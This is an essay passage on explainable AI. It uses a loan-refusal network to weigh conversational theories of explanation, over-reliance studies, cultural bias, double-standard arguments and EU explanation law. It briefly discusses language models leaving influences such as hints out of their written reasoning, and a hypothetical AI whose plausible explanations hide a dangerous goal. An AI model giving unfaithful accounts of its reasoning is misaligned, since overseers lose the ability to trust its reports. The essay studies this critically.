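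People and language models both give explanations that sound right for the kind of question asked, and both leave out influences that nobody would think to mention. A student who explains why she named Tide by saying that her mother uses it is giving a familiar kind of explanation, and so is a model that explains its addition by writing that it carried the one. An outsider can discover the error in either case by changing the suspected cause and asking again.

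People and models are less alike in why they give false explanations. Shoppers may deny that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly, and people who notice a swapped photograph may be too polite to object. A model can leave out a hint simply because explanations in its training text rarely mention hints, or because later training rewarded answers that looked well argued. Neither reason requires the model to have been embarrassed or to have knowingly concealed the hint.

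The evidence for self-knowledge in people and in models also differs in kind. Morris and colleagues' participants reported how they had weighed nine attributes over 100 choices, and their reports were more accurate than those of observers who had seen every choice. Lindsey showed that a model can sometimes detect a single concept planted in its internal state. His evidence is more direct because he controlled that state himself, but it covers much less of what goes into a decision.

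A model's written reasoning has no close counterpart in the confabulation studies. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so their words could not have produced the choice. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the writing can be part of how it reaches that answer, like a person's working on paper. The bank can therefore check the reasoning for a long multiplication by altering a line and letting the model continue. But for a loan decision that the model could have made without writing anything, altering the applicant's file is a better test.

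## Explanation as communication with an audience

An explanation can be true and still be useless to the person who asked for it. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Denis Hilton (1991) therefore divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out what most probably caused the event, then fits the answer to the listener's question and to what the listener already knows.

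One of his examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and one failed. An investigator would cite the seals to somebody asking about the shuttle's design, and the cold to somebody asking about the decision to launch. Both answers come from the same account of the accident and are equally likely to be true.

### The rules of conversation

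Hilton takes his rules for the second stage from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, held that people who cooperate in a conversation expect each other to follow four kinds of maxim:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

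If you are helping Grice mend a car and he needs four screws, he expects you to hand him four, not two or six.

People adjust their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. In an experiment that Miller describes, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick an unusual factor that they thought the listener hadn't heard of. *Attribution in Conversational Context* adds that speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew.

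Saying too much can also weaken an explanation. Tetlock and Boettger told people how many hours a week a student called David spent studying and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants learned that the facts had been selected at random, which suggests that people had assumed anything they were told must matter. If applicants read letters in the same way, a bank that lists every feature in a man's file will weaken the impact of the two that decided his case.

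The maxims allow an explanation to cite facts that the listener already knows. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, imagine Bob, who knows that a burnt house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained lately, but doesn't know how fires start. "It had a thatched roof" is still a good answer to why the house burnt, because Bob didn't know the causal connection. Likewise, our applicant knows what he owes but may not know that the bank counts it against him.

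### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank explains our applicant's refusal twice. It writes to him:

> We refused your application because your debts are 10,000 euros above your income and you have paid late twice. Either reason would have been enough. We would lend to you if you had at most one late payment and your debts were no more than 5,000 euros above your income.

It gives the engineer who maintains the network a different note:

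Both hidden units were at 1, so the score was 2, above the threshold of 0.5. Ablating only one unit doesn't change the refusal, but ablating both produces an approval. The second unit doesn't depend on income, so the network refuses anyone with two late payments, however much they earn.

The letter passes a check against the network. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal, and the changes the letter describes would lower the applicant's score to exactly 0.5, which counts as an approval. The engineer's note also passes, since it matches the ablations and the formula for h2 leaves out income. But the applicant wouldn't learn what to change from the note, and the engineer wouldn't learn which unit to look at from the letter.

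A bank that uses a neural network to assess applicants can explain a refusal differently to different readers and still describe the network accurately. But a brief explanation can mislead even when it is true. People like a single cause, so the bank might write only "because you have paid late twice". The late payments were enough for a refusal, but the applicant will assume that the bank has told him what he needs to know, wait for one late payment to leave his record, and reapply. The network will then refuse him again because of his debts.

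Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In his example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The answer may be true, but the listener will wonder whether the friend is a thief. An explanation of a model can mislead in the same way, so a test of its faithfulness has to check what a reader would infer from it as well as what it states.

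Harding and colleagues have a formula for choosing between messages. A message m is worth

U(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a)

where π(a | m) is the probability that the listener does a after hearing m, and R(a) is how well a would in fact turn out for him. The speaker subtracts the cost of producing and understanding the message. Suppose the loan is worth 10 to our applicant and nothing else counts. If nine in ten people who get the short letter deal only with their late payments, and the tenth deals with both problems, that letter is worth 1. If nine in ten readers of the full letter deal with both, it is worth 9, which easily covers the cost of two more sentences.

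The formula favours the full letter for good reasons, but it has no separate term for truth. The bank could write that it lends only to people with no late payments and no debts above their income. This is false, but it is short, and an applicant who believed and acted on it would get his loan. Grice avoided this problem by suggesting that the other maxims apply only once the speaker is being truthful. An explanation of a network should also have to be truthful before its brevity or usefulness counts.

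Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose giving different readers different kinds of explanation. After a loan decision, an auditor would get a report of feature importance, and the applicant would get a narrative, typically written by a language model, that answers "Why does this make sense?" They require the narrative to be truthful, but not to come from the model's internal processes. I think this requirement is too weak. A narrative about why lenders avoid people with large debts would read the same even if the network had refused our applicant for applying at night. It might justify a refusal, but he couldn't use it to find out why the network refused him. They base their proposal on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and illustrate it with mock-ups, so we don't yet know how people would respond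 to a working system.

### Whether an explanation can be too human

Miller quotes Hilton as writing that "Someone explains something to someone." If every explanation is for somebody, it seems odd to complain that explanations of neural networks are too human, since an explanation can leave out mechanisms its audience doesn't need to know about.

This is a good reply to complaints about an explanation's length, vocabulary or choice of causes, but it doesn't help when the explanation gets the causes wrong. Hilton's own experiments show why. In one scenario, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. People who learned that the blow was a routine factory test found "the hammer hit it" less informative and less relevant, since a fault in the glass now seemed more worth mentioning, but they believed just as firmly that the blow had broken the watch. In another scenario, a man blames his factory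 for his lung cancer. When people learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less confident that the factory had caused it.

In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems between an analyst's reading of the evidence and the account she then gives to a recipient. An analyst who labels h1 "restaurant owner" has already misread the evidence, and wording her account carefully will not correct the error. The objection that a method is too human is most serious at the reading stage, because familiar categories can determine what the analyst finds.

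Philosophers also disagree about what an explanation is. On one view, it is the set of facts that produced the event, whether or not anybody knows them. The explanation of the refusal is then in the model's weights and the applicant's file, and each of the bank's two accounts gives part of it. On the other view, an explanation is what gives a person understanding, so the engineer's note explains nothing to an applicant who can't follow it. According to Harding and colleagues, formal theories have mostly focused on a relation between facts and treated the listener as peripheral, while theories that start from the listener have mostly stayed informal.

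Räz thinks a good explanation must be both understandable to people and grounded in facts. He sees two threats to its objectivity, one for each requirement.

If explanation is communication with an audience, it may depend too much on the person receiving it. The quality of an explanation shouldn't vary with that person's mood. A refused loan applicant may choose the question, such as which small changes to his application would have got him the loan, but the answer depends on where the network's output switches from refusal to approval, which he doesn't control. In science, a community decides what counts as understandable, which limits the influence of individual taste, although the community can be wrong. Refused applicants have no such community to appeal to.

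The other threat is inaccuracy, because making something easy to grasp usually means omitting or distorting parts of it. Räz asks that people at least label their simplifications, but warns that later users often drop the labels. Labeling is especially difficult in letters to laypeople. The bank may mislead the applicant if it doesn't explain how its short version differs from the full one, but explaining the difference may overwhelm him. An expert could explain it to each applicant, but this would cost much more than a standard letter.

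The audience can determine which question an explanation answers, how detailed it is and how it is worded, but not whether two late payments are enough for a refusal.

### What explanations do to their readers

Researchers have to test whether a reader has understood an explanation. The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues suggested that people can rely on a model more without getting measurably better at predicting its output. Earlier experiments had similar results. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) summarise several of them in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* and report that most explanation methods help less than expected and sometimes make people rely on an AI system too much.

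He and colleagues tested whether conversation would work better. Their 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from eleven features, including income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI system's prediction with explanations and could change their minds. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard, while others used a chat interface and picked questions, such as what minimum change to the applicant's profile would reverse the prediction. The answers came from five standard methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. In another version, a language model powered the conversation, so people could ask questions more freely and got more fluent answers.

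People understood the system better and trusted it more with the chat interface than with the dashboard, though He and colleagues call both improvements limited. Users of both interfaces clearly over-relied on the system, following its advice when they shouldn't have, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

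Hilton's two stages may explain this. Conversation improves the second stage, because people get answers to their own questions in words they can follow, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate. A participant who finds the answers helpful may feel more confident, even though she has gained hardly any evidence that the applicant will repay. The study used one task, chosen partly because laypeople are familiar with it, and professional loan officers might be harder to persuade.

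### Whose conversation it is

The maxims don't specify how much information a listener requires or what counts as relevant, and both may differ between cultures. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) cite psychological studies in which people from individualist, mostly Western cultures tended to explain behaviour by beliefs, attitudes and character. People from collectivist cultures, in countries such as India, Korea and China, more often cited social roles, norms and circumstances. For example, the first group might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, while the second might point to his poverty. In other experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, so an explanation that gives "no more than is required" may need to be longer for some audiences than for others.

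Peters and Carman analysed 206 user studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, that tested explanations of AI on people. They selected these from 2,523 search results. Most of the studies sampled only Western populations and didn't consider relevant cultural differences, but still drew conclusions about people in general. Peters and Carman also checked more than 30 literature reviews, most of which didn't mention the problem. They cite estimates that Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries have 12% of the world's population, and collectivist cultures about 70%.

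They found no study that tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two styles of AI explanation, so the case for redesigning explanations is still indirect. They also warn against treating countries as uniform. But their evidence weakens any argument that generalizes about how people explain things, including the argument that software should cite a network's beliefs because everybody expects it to.

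The alternative wordings that Peters and Carman propose also have to be true of the model. One system in their review told students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. They suggest saying instead that the exercise suited most other users at that level. This removes the doubtful claim about thinking but adds a claim about other users, which somebody has to check. A bank could similarly write that customers with two late payments have often defaulted, but that would explain the network's training rather than this refusal.

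### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

He and colleagues mention two remedies that reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin gave users a tutorial on the AI system's limitations. Buçinca and colleagues used "cognitive forcing", design features that push people to engage more thoughtfully with an explanation.

Miller has since proposed a larger change, which is to give people evidence for and against each option. The network refuses the woman with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and two late payments. Under Miller's proposal, the loan officer would see the late payments as evidence against lending and the woman's income, 10,000 euros above her debts, as evidence for it. The officer could then weigh evidence that a bare refusal would have hidden.

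The woman's spare income did not affect her score, though. Because h1 can't fall below zero, she would have scored the same if she had earned exactly what she owed. The spare income recorded in her file may be a good reason to lend, and the officer should know about it, but a designer who presented it as part of the network's assessment would be misdescribing the network, because nothing in its arithmetic counts in her favour.

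The two-stage procedure that He and colleagues used would be a good way to test this design. Researchers could compare officers' first and second decisions on cases like hers, where the network is probably wrong, and count how often the evidence for lending improved a decision.

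## Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

A bank officer who refuses a loan usually gives a sentence or two of reasons, and hardly anybody asks to examine the process behind them. People who want engineers to explain a network's calculations seem to be asking more of a machine than of the officer. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues value explanations but are sceptical of such demands. They suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be.

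Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
2. If they are, the demand that they be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The demand is therefore mistaken.

Evidence from psychology supports the first premise, including studies in which people confidently gave false accounts of their own choices. The second premise rests on what we already accept. If a doctor's or a judge's stated reasons are good enough, similar statements about a machine should be too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues therefore prefer explanations that resemble statements of belief and purpose over descriptions of a system's architecture. Zerilli later developed this view on his own.

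### Whether networks are as transparent as people

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters disputes the first premise. He accepts that people often misreport why they made a decision, but argues that giving a reason also commits them to it. If a loan officer says she refused a man because of his debts, her colleagues will expect her to refuse others with the same debts, and will call her inconsistent if she doesn't. This gives her an incentive to act on the reason she gave, an effect philosophers call mindshaping. She may start refusing people because of their debts even if that wasn't why she refused the first man.

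Peters finds evidence for this in follow-ups to the swapped-photograph experiment. When participants chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then told some of them that their positive rating applied to the opposite statement. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a view they had never expressed. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

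People may change their behavior to match the explanations they give, but explanation software does not change the network it describes. In Peters's example, a model predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, using records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The software reports that the model relied on age when it relied on ethnicity. Because of the correlation, this false explanation will often predict the model's output correctly, but it remains uncorrected until an engineer notices. A person who wrongly cited age might start paying attention to age. Engineers could in principle force the model to follow its explanation, but that would defeat the purpose of using a complicated model.

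This is a good reason to take people's stated reasons seriously as a guide to what they will do next. It helps the man the officer has already refused less, because he asked about his own case, and if her answer was false, her later consistency doesn't make it true. Mindshaping also doesn't guarantee good reasons. Strandberg's participants became more consistent by keeping an opinion that the experimenters had planted.

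Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones. He acknowledges that weakness of will can stop people from acting on their reasons, and he knew of no study that compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions. His claim is still enough to refute the first premise if the premise covers every decision. A defender could narrow the premise to most decisions, or to a particular job.

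A defender could also point out that a network can be consistent without making a commitment. The loan network will refuse everybody with two late payments until someone changes its weights, whatever reasons the bank gives in its letters, whereas the officer may be stricter after a bad night. If the bank can find a faithful explanation of the network, that explanation would therefore predict the network's next decision better than the officer's promise predicts hers.

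Language models also complicate the comparison, since Peters was writing about a separate program that explains a network's output. When a language model writes that it refused somebody because of his debts, that explanation becomes part of its input for the rest of the conversation and can affect its later answers. A researcher could measure this effect by giving the model a second applicant with the same debts, once with the earlier explanation in the conversation and once without. The explanation won't affect the next customer's conversation, though, unless the bank's software carries it over.

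Peters also argues that hidden processes in people can have a different origin from those in networks. A doctor may have learned explicit rules for a diagnosis, practised them until they became automatic, and forgotten how to state them. Her judgment is now opaque even to her, but other doctors examined the rules behind it. A network finds its own correlations in data, and perhaps nobody has examined them. This difference is real, but it doesn't always favour people, because doctors also absorb stereotypes that nobody has examined, as Peters admits.

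He also discusses Jocelyn Maclure's objection that courts and professions have checks on human decisions that make up for individual limitations. A bank could add similar checks to a network, such as a right of appeal to a person, so the objection applies mainly to networks that organisations use without such checks.

### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Hill disputes only the second premise. He thinks the important difference between people and AI systems lies in their hidden processes. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings and work in much the same way, so we have a fair idea of what their hidden processes can lead to. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Two systems could have very different hidden processes yet produce equally sensible reasons.

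Hill's most dramatic example comes from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who fear that a powerful AI system might follow its instructions in a strange and disastrous way, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No person would decide to do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. A plausible explanation from the system would make things worse by hiding the danger.

In response to worries about biased algorithms, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people are biased too, and that regulators could require software upgrades much as professions require continuing education. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply if a network only copies human racism. But a network may also discriminate in new ways. Auditors know to check whether a loan officer treats Black applicants worse than white applicants with the same finances, but a network might disadvantage some group through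 a combination of postcode, phone model and time of application that no auditor has thought to test.

Hill describes people's hidden processes as "stable, uniform, and safe". "Safe" seems too strong, given how much harm people have done for motives they didn't recognise or admit. He needs only the weaker claim that we know better what to watch for in people than in AI systems. He also denies applying a double standard. He argues that we shouldn't let a new kind of human being make our decisions either, if their minds varied as much as AI systems do and they might care as little about the rest of us.

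Hill's premises still don't establish his conclusion that AI should be more transparent. If a network is riskier than an officer, the bank could test it more often or let it make only small loans, and neither precaution would make the network more transparent. Where transparency would help, it must be a kind that people don't normally provide. An extra sentence about what the network "believed" would reveal the combination of postcode, phone and time only if somebody had already found it.

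The second premise is also weaker if people overestimate human transparency. It treats our acceptance of human decision makers as a sign that they are transparent enough, but that acceptance is poor evidence if customers accept an officer's explanation because they overestimate how well she knows her own reasons. A customer who learned this might equally conclude that the bank can hold its network to a looser standard or that it should hold its officers to a stricter one, for instance by having two of them judge the same file separately.

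Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, argue that automated systems should be more transparent than people. Malfunctions are a clear case in which an explanation suited to a person isn't enough. Suppose a software update starts sending debts to the loan network in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands. The woman with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and no late payments now appears to have a debt of 30. Her h1 is 26, and the network refuses her. "The network believed that she owed 300,000 euros" is a fair account of her refusal. She can learn from it what to dispute, but the bank can't learn which line of code to repair, or that thousands of other customers have the same problem.

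If an officer misread a figure, we could show her the page again without having to explain how her visual system works. To repair the network, an engineer has to trace the number through the software, and Zerilli himself accepts that repairs require this sort of knowledge. The stricter standard here concerns what the bank must be able to find out. It doesn't follow that the applicant's refusal letter should be longer or more technical than one from a human officer.

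### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already treats fully automated decisions differently from human ones. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they usually have a right to contest the decision before a human. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment about the refused mobile phone customer, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this information must contain.

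The contract would have cost the customer 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

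The judges in Luxembourg asked for something easier to read. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and intelligibly, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. A merely plausible explanation is therefore not enough, nor is a faithful one that only an engineer could follow. If the Austrian court confirmed that the agency's equally weighted result differed from the score that led to the refusal, the agency would also have to explain why.

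The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and existing software can search for one. But our first applicant's refusal is overdetermined, so a bank that tested one change at a time could truthfully tell him that no single change would have made a difference. To give him a useful explanation, the bank has to tell him that he needs both changes.

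Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This procedure also lets someone with more expertise than the customer examine the information behind the company's explanation. Under the ruling, Austria can't keep a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

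A credit agency can't escape these duties just because another company makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The customer therefore keeps the right if an officer merely follows the score, but this is less clear if the officer weighs the score against other evidence.

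Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable in July. The amended *Article 113* delays the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by certain product safety laws.

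Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, so on its own it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify credit systems as high-risk don't apply yet. Someone refused a loan probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is a firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

### Whether current methods can supply what the law asks for

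Legislators tend to describe the explanations they want in words that fit a human decision maker. For example, a 2022 Canadian bill proposed requiring "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that the most common explanation methods often can't provide these.

Babic and Cohen criticize explanations that come from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. They call such methods "insincere-by-design" because the surrogate had no part in the decision. They add that the explanations aren't unique, because an engineer has to choose how to measure the surrogate's errors and how simple to make it, and mathematics doesn't determine either choice.

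An applicant can lose time and money by following such an explanation. If the bank relied on the surrogate described earlier, which looks only at debts and income, the bank would tell our applicant to pay off 5,000 euros of debt. If he did, the network would still reject his new application because of his late payments.

Babic and Cohen, like Rudin, recommend interpretable models instead. They acknowledge that these models are less accurate in some fields, and they want lawmakers to weigh that loss openly rather than pretend that explanation software removes it. Our bank would lose nothing by switching to its two-part rule, but a hospital that replaced an image classifier with a few readable rules might miss tumours.

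Their criticism is weaker against a counterfactual that the bank finds by running the network itself, so the bank can still supply the kind of information the Court suggested.

But a counterfactual can't do everything that an officer's reasons can. Babic and Cohen point out that we use people's motives to decide whether to blame them. If our applicant learned that an officer had refused him out of spite, he would be right to resent her. Learning that he needed one fewer late payment to be approved gives him no grounds to resent a network, though he might reasonably blame the bank for using a rule with no exceptions.

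Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, make a broader objection by asking why the law wants reasons at all. They identify four functions:

- Having to give reasons makes a decision maker slow down and decide more carefully.
- Reasons help the person affected to challenge the decision.
- Giving reasons treats that person as someone who deserves an answer, and the decision maker as someone who acts for reasons.
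- Reasons make people more willing to accept the decision maker's authority.

They argue that explanations of AI systems fail at the first three and do well at the fourth, which is a worrying combination. A judge who has to write an opinion may discover that her first inclination was indefensible, but a network computes the same score whether or not software will explain it afterwards. Explanations should also help people challenge decisions, but the usual charts of feature importance mean little to most people, and a lender has an incentive to keep explanations vague. Yet even empty explanations can persuade. The paper cites research from 2019 in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no real content.

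The argument about careful decisions leaves out the people who build and use the network. Suppose a bank discovers that its network counts night applications against customers. The bank might accept this as long as nobody finds out. If it had to tell customers "we refused you because you applied at night", its lawyers would probably ask the engineers to remove that input first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention possible effects on designers and users but expect them to be small. That seems too pessimistic where the law requires a faithful explanation and a regulator can check it. Where a merely plausible explanation is enough, the lawyers would have no reason to ask for the change.

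Their doubts about challenging decisions apply more to charts than to short statements that someone has tested on the network. The 2025 judgment, issued after their paper, rules out explanations that a customer can't understand. The fourth function is still a problem, because a clear and accurate letter may persuade an applicant to accept a refusal that he ought to dispute.

### Whether there can be a right to reasons that nobody has

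Taylor asks whether a right to explanation can exist if automated systems have no reasons to give. She separates the case for wanting explanations from the case for a right to them. A right places a burden on somebody, so its defenders have to show that the benefit justifies the burden. And there can't be a right to something nobody can provide.

Taylor begins with a simple kind of explanation, which names a factor that made a difference to the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. From that explanation she can learn what to change. But to judge whether the decision was fair, she also has to know why borrowing history counted. A long history might be good evidence that people handle credit responsibly, or it might merely be more common among the rich. In the second case, the bank could be making existing inequality worse. Taylor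 thinks that people who ask why a factor counted sometimes want a reason in the full sense, including a motive and a justification, and that it may not make sense to ask an automated system for one.

One answer is that the woman should put her second question to the bank. The network can't justify the weight it gives to borrowing history, but the bank chose to use the network and can say whether it considers that factor fair. Taylor replies that companies often hide their reasons too. This is a serious obstacle in practice, but hidden reasons differ from missing ones because a court can order a company to disclose what it knows. A bank might also have to admit that it had never considered the question, which would be useful for a regulator to know.

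The right in the Austrian case mostly avoids Taylor's difficulty. The judgment refers to the reasons that led to a decision, but a company can comply by describing how it used a person's data and what would have changed the result. It doesn't have to show that the network had a motive. Taylor's first challenge still applies to large networks, since she doubts that anyone can reliably identify which factors made a difference in very complex systems.

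Taylor also warns that a serious right to explanation would expose companies to far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers or actuaries. She doesn't treat this as decisive, since those industries may need an overhaul. But it makes the right harder to justify and revives the complaint about double standards. A bank could fairly ask why it must explain its network's use of borrowing history when its officers used the same factor for decades without explaining it. That complaint supports questioning the officers at least as much as it supports exempting the network.

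Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. She argues that we can object to a system that consistently favours the rich, whatever happens inside it. A regulator could compare a bank's refusals across districts and income groups without interpreting the model's hidden units. She admits it is unclear how well this would protect individuals' control over their own lives. Statistics on refusals might show that a credit agency treats a whole district unfairly, but the Austrian customer couldn't learn from them which of her data had counted against her, or whether those data were correct.
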